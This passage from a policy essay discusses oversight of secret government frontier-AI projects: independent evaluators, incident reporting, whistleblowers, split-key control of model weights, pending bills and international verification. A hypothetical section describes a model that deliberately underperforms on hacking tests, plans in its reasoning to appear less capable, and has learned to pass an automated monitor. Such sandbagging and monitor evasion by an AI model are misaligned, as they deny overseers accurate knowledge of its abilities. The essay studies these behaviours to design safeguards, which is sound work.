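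Published levels would make it harder for officials to relax the standards quietly, and would give an inspector something to check a secret project against. They would also show rivals which abilities the government worries about, though rivals could probably guess most of this. The bigger danger is a secret annex full of exceptions. Publishing the number of waivers each year, as Biden's 2024 framework required, would at least show how often agencies used them.

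In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes one set of public criteria for Executive Order 14409. NIST, the federal standards agency, would consult the NSA and CISA and publish what an organisation must do to qualify as a "trusted partner" with early access to new models. A hospital network or power company could then see whether it qualified, and officials would find it harder to favour friends. Publishing the criteria needn't reveal anything about the secret benchmark.

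### Evaluators with the power to stop a run

The same proposal would add an outside assessor to address the NSA's double role in setting the threshold for a covered model and deciding which models exceed it. The assessor would come from one of the federally funded research centres that universities and nonprofits run for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or a security centre at MITRE. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from the companies they would assess. The extra step would take time, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

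This would make the testing of companies' models more independent, but it wouldn't work nearly as well for a model the Pentagon had trained, because the Pentagon sponsors several of these centres and they would be judging their own sponsor's work. A cleared evaluator of government work needs a budget and a boss outside the agency that runs the project.

Hastings-Woodhouse's board comes closer. One precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints and the Senate confirms up to five members, no more than three from one party. The Department of Energy must give the board access and answer its recommendations, but can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AI board's decisions to be binding, with a supermajority required for steps that might be irreversible. If that meant four votes out of five, any two members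 could block a training run.

A president could weaken such a board by leaving seats empty, much as the privacy board lost its quorum in 2025. Congress could guard against this by making the board's approval a condition of training, so that the project would stop if the board lost its quorum. The president's lawyers would probably argue that this interferes with the powers of the commander-in-chief, and it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

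OpenAI prefers a weaker evaluator. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give CAISI, the civilian testing centre, access to classified computers and make its tests compulsory for the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. Anthropic published a rival plan eight days later that would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail.

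Neither kind of test would help much if evaluators saw a secret model only when it was finished. The framework with the hazard levels would put examiners inside AI developers, as the Pentagon does in its contractors' factories. Examiners inside a secret project could watch training as it happened, but they would need to rotate because they might come to identify with the people they worked beside every day.

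### Secret incident reports and protected staff

OpenAI's plan would make companies report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". A similar rule for agencies wouldn't cover secret models still in training, so it would miss some of the most important incidents. Khan adds that OpenAI doesn't define a critical safety incident. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later the definition of the incidents it covers still wasn't settled.

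A rule for secret projects could avoid some of this argument by listing the events a project must report: a model falsifying a record, evading a monitor, gaining unauthorized access or hiding an ability during a test. People would still disagree about borderline cases, but an engineer wouldn't have to prove that a catastrophe was likely.

Regular reports matter too, because an engineer may not recognise an incident. In 2025, OpenAI's safety rules called for new tests each time a model's effective computing power doubled. That measure combines the computing used in training with improvements in the algorithms. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. Over a hundredfold increase, these rules would trigger six, three and two rounds of tests respectively, so the threshold greatly affects how soon anyone would notice a problem.

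For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the NSA could run the new system because it has the experience. But if the dangerous model belonged to the NSA, the agency would be carrying warnings about itself, so another office should be able to send them.

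Hastings-Woodhouse would send reports to the board, designated officials and two teams within the project, but not to Congress. A stronger version would also require the project to notify the congressional intelligence and armed services committees of every serious incident. More people would then know the secret, but those committees already handle comparable ones.

Staff also need a way to object when the evidence is ambiguous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends technical disagreements to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command. Someone else can present the case so that the objector stays anonymous, and the objector can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AI project to have a similar process, open to contractors as well as government employees.

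Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. That is difficult to show for a risk nobody can measure. One proposal that Hastings-Woodhouse cites would therefore protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This lower standard would bring more false alarms. Anonymity might not protect whistleblowers in a small project, where everyone knows who ran which test.

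### Limits on use and divided control of the weights

A model can pass every safety test and still give too much power to the people who control it. Proposals to restrict how the government uses a secret model are less developed than proposals for testing one. Anthropic tried to bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance through its contract, and the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with other suppliers. A law would cover every supplier's models and the government's own.

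The HALO Act, a bill that the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced in June, shows how that could work for weapons. It would require a named human commander to have the final say over the use of force. It would also require a review before the Pentagon develops or fields an autonomous weapon, and continued testing afterwards. A law on domestic use could work similarly. It could bar agencies from using a secret frontier model to monitor Americans without a warrant or to influence an election. It could also name the official responsible and require the project to log every request. Someone outside the project would have to read the log for it to be useful.

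Divided control would make it harder for one person to use or copy the model secretly. The US military already requires two authorised people to be present when anyone handles a nuclear weapon. An AI project could encrypt the model's weights and divide the key among several offices. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979.

In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each office receives one point on the line. Lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so one office alone learns nothing about the key. Any two offices can draw the line and find the key. With a parabola instead of a line, the project could require any three of five offices, so that neither the agency nor the White House could unlock the weights alone.

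Dividing the key between offices protects a stored model much better than a running one. Once the offices have unlocked the weights and loaded them onto chips, someone who controls the computers may be able to copy the weights. The offices could also disagree during an emergency, when the government needs the model quickly. The project would therefore need physical security and a record of who had used the model, as well as the divided key.

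### When secrecy should end

Under the current classification order, officials normally set a release date ten years ahead. A warning about a training method would come too late to help, because by then developers would either have found the problem themselves or have stopped using the method.

Congress could set shorter limits that vary by the kind of secret. A safety finding might become public after 90 days, an attack on a cipher once most users had replaced the cipher, and a model's weights only when they were no longer dangerous. Officials would sometimes need more time, but the thousands of patent secrecy orders still in force suggest that renewals easily become routine. Hastings-Woodhouse's rule for pauses could help by requiring approval for each extension from someone more senior, preferably outside the project.

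The government already has a process for deciding whether to tell companies about software flaws that its agencies discover. Officials from several agencies weigh a flaw's value for spying against the harm of leaving everyone exposed. A similar group could review AI findings, with a stronger presumption in favor of disclosing safety problems. An intelligence agency gains little from keeping quiet about a training method that makes models deceptive, unless it wants foreign models to have that fault. Even then, keeping quiet would leave the fault in American models too.

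### A model that deceives its testers

Suppose a government laboratory is secretly training a model based on a company's model. The model does badly on hacking tests, but a tester finds that it easily solves similar problems that don't look like tests. Its written reasoning includes a plan to appear less capable. The tester suspects the cause is a recent change in training, which rewards the model for reasoning that passes an automated monitor. Several companies use the same method.

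The first three steps in the table follow Hastings-Woodhouse's plan. The deadlines after that are illustrative.

| Time after discovery | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The tester | Tells the duty officer, who stops the run and saves a copy of the model |
| Within 1 hour | The tester | Sends written reasons to the audit and risk-monitoring teams |
| Within several more hours | Those teams, if the threat seems credible | Alert the board and a senior official in the executive branch |
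| Within 24 hours | The laboratory | Gives cleared outside evaluators the saved model and its training records |
| Within 3 days | The board | Notifies the intelligence and armed services committees |
| Within 7 days | The evaluators and the board | Try to reproduce the result and warn the companies that use the method |
| Within 90 days | A group of agencies | Publishes the finding or explains to Congress why it must wait |

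The duty officer shouldn't use the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The president could also order a halt, but only through the duty officer, because the data centre has no outside connection and so can't be switched off remotely. Only the board could let the training resume.

Letting a junior employee stop the run creates a risk of sabotage, because a foreign agent could keep stopping it by inventing safety concerns. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a milder rule, under which staff would request a pause and the audit or risk-monitoring team would quickly decide, but this might be too slow in an emergency. Another way to limit the damage is to require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. If the laboratory has $5 billion of equipment that will last four years, an idle day wastes about $3.4 million of it and an idle hour about $140,000, so the project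 could afford a few false alarms.

The outside evaluators matter because one suspicious test result is weak evidence of deception. Suppose 2% of models at this stage are deceptive, and the test flags 90% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. Among 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 49, so the probability that a flagged model is deceptive is 18 out of 67, or about 27%. If a second, equally accurate test also flags the model, the probability rises to about 87%. This assumes the two tests make independent mistakes, so the evaluators should design their own test instead of repeating the laboratory's.

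The laboratory will be tempted to train the model until the warning signs disappear. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty fixes like this can reinforce the bad behaviour. Here, the model might just stop writing its plan down. The board should therefore want an explanation of the cause and a test the laboratory hasn't used in training.

The companies need to know what the model did, which training method probably caused it and how to test for it, but they don't need the weights, the secret data or the name of the laboratory. Intelligence agencies already write some reports in two parts so that they can share the less sensitive part more widely. If the report on the model were split in the same way, CAISI could send the less sensitive part to the companies, and each could run the test on its own models without relying on the government's conclusion.

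The warning would still suggest that the government had been training or closely studying an advanced model, so officials might delay it, especially if rivals didn't know about the project. But millions of people could be using the companies' models, and nobody at the companies would know to look for the fault. If the board needed the laboratory's permission to send the warning, the people with the most to hide would decide whether it was sent.

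### Would the bills before Congress cover this?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had proposed by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both rely on independent verification organisations, outside bodies that would check how well companies manage their risks.

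The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improved and require human oversight of automated research. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. The bill would also require incident reports and impose civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill was still a discussion draft in December.

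The sponsors present these as rules for companies. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would oversee AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". One of its sponsors said it focused "only on the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Such a law would probably not cover a model that an agency trained for itself and never sold.

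| Proposal | Who would check the model? | Who could block it? | Would it reach the government's own models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Federal government | Probably not, if an agency trains and uses the model itself |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Federal government, by refusing approval | Probably not, because the duty concerns release |
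| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary | Perhaps a contractor's work, but the sponsors describe no duties for agencies |
| Federation of American Scientists' changes to Executive Order 14409 | Federally funded research centres | Nobody; the scheme stays voluntary | No, they concern companies' models |

The SAFE AI Act could still help with classified adaptation. Its evaluators would see a company's original model, and might also see the secret version if they had clearances and the company trained that version on its own premises. They would not see the secret version if an agency took a copy of the model and continued the training itself. None of the three bills would clearly require the laboratory to tell anyone about the deceptive model.

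One rule in OpenAI's plan would forbid agencies to use frontier systems on government computers unless the systems had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. The evaluation would cover the version in use and its safeguards as well as the underlying model. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this rule, since its own models would probably qualify, but the rule would also apply to a secret adaptation that nobody had tested. It would not address accidents during training, and its value would depend on who was allowed to do the evaluation.

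An older bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would create a programme of classified tests. AGORA, a database of AI laws, describes it as a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The bill's text on congress.wiki calls for a plan that summarises what the tests find, including "scheming behaviors", which comes close to the case of the deceptive model. But the Department of Energy is also a likely owner of any government AI project, so the same department could oversee both the tester and the developer.

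Congress could close much of this gap by applying the duties in any of these bills to federal agencies and their contractors. Secret projects would report to cleared evaluators and committees instead of publishing. The amendment would be short but probably hard to pass, because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would object and more committees would want a say. The executive branch isn't filling the gap either. Its AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, but that order, like the bills, applies to companies.

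### What countries could tell each other

A government can reveal a good deal about a secret programme without giving away how it works. In 2010, the United States announced that it had 5,113 warheads in its nuclear stockpile, a number of no use to anyone trying to build one. Governments could make similar declarations about AI:

- whether they train frontier models themselves, and which agency is responsible;
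- roughly how much computing power they use for it;
- which tests a model must pass, and who can stop a training run;
- whether they have paused a run for safety reasons.

Such declarations would be easy to make and might correct a rival's exaggerated fears. But a government could easily leave out a hidden project, and other countries would have to rely on their spies to notice.

A channel for incidents could be useful even between governments that don't trust each other's declarations. In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI, and the US side also announced a channel for AI incidents. Washington and Moscow set a Cold War precedent in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.

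For classified AI, the channel would matter most if a secret American model attacked a Chinese system without orders. In their first message, American officials could identify the affected computers, say that the attack was unauthorised and confirm that the model was off, without having to explain its purpose or design. China might not believe them, but it would have something to check before retaliating. The channel would fail if officials had to declassify the project before using it, because that could take longer than the crisis.

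Hastings-Woodhouse would go further and tell China when an American project had paused because of a serious danger, ideally with evidence China could verify. The purpose would be to start treaty talks. China might use the pause to catch up. The evidence might also show China how to get the dangerous capability, though the United States could reduce that risk by demonstrating the model's behaviour without handing over the training method.

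A treaty would need a way to check compliance. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests developing verification methods in a national laboratory outside the AI project, where researchers would need less strict clearances and could work with foreigners. One idea is to build controls into the chips so that they need a licence to run or can't join a large cluster. RAND researchers thought this was possible but might take several years. Rivals have cooperated on verification before. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways to monitor each other's nuclear explosions while still competing to build weapons.

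*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the most ambitious plan. An International AI Agency, similar to the agency that inspects nuclear sites, would set common safeguards and check that countries follow them. Countries without an approved system of regulation couldn't import advanced chips. This threat could be effective because many steps in the chip supply chain depend on only one to three companies, but it would be less effective against a country that learned to make its own chips.

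Belfield describes one check that might suit secret sites. An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run can't answer in time, so the auditor learns that it is in use without learning what it is computing. This works only for chips the auditor knows about.

Belfield's plan would mainly reassure governments that companies weren't training frontier models in secret. Extending it to governments would be harder. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers don't have to open their weapons sites to inspectors. An AI agency with the same exception could inspect Google's data centres but not the NSA's. Belfield also proposes a joint frontier project between the United States, its allies and companies. More governments would know what the project was doing, but China would have little reason to feel safer.

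### Would strict oversight lose the race?

All of this takes time, and a government that starts a secret project probably does so because it fears losing a race. If each of the board's four main reviews took two weeks, they would add eight weeks to every model and use up most of a three-month lead. A less careful rival could get ahead and then use its model to widen the gap, so officials might reasonably think the safety rules had made the country less safe.

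Much of the system would cause little delay, because published rules, incident reports and protection for staff don't require anyone to stop training. The long pauses would come when evaluators found a serious problem or developers couldn't show that the next step was safe. If evaluators found a serious problem, stopping may also be the better military choice. A commander can't rely on a model that deceives its testers, and a rival that copied the training method might have the same problem.

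Officials may also misjudge their rivals' progress. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later thought they had taken risks because of inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that caused a panic in Washington and on the stock market, but later analysis suggested that its performance was predictable from existing trends. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the people who assess rivals to be separate from those building AGI, who would have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

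More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. A government would find it easier to join such an effort if it already had a way to pause its own projects and prove it had done so.

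None of this removes the danger if a rival really is close and careless. Hastings-Woodhouse would leave strategic decisions to policymakers and the geopolitics division and limit the board, as far as possible, to technical safety. She accepts that fear of a rival could still affect how much risk the board tolerates. As a safeguard, board members could write down their estimate of the danger before they see any intelligence about the race. They could still decide to go ahead, but Congress could later see how much risk they had knowingly accepted.
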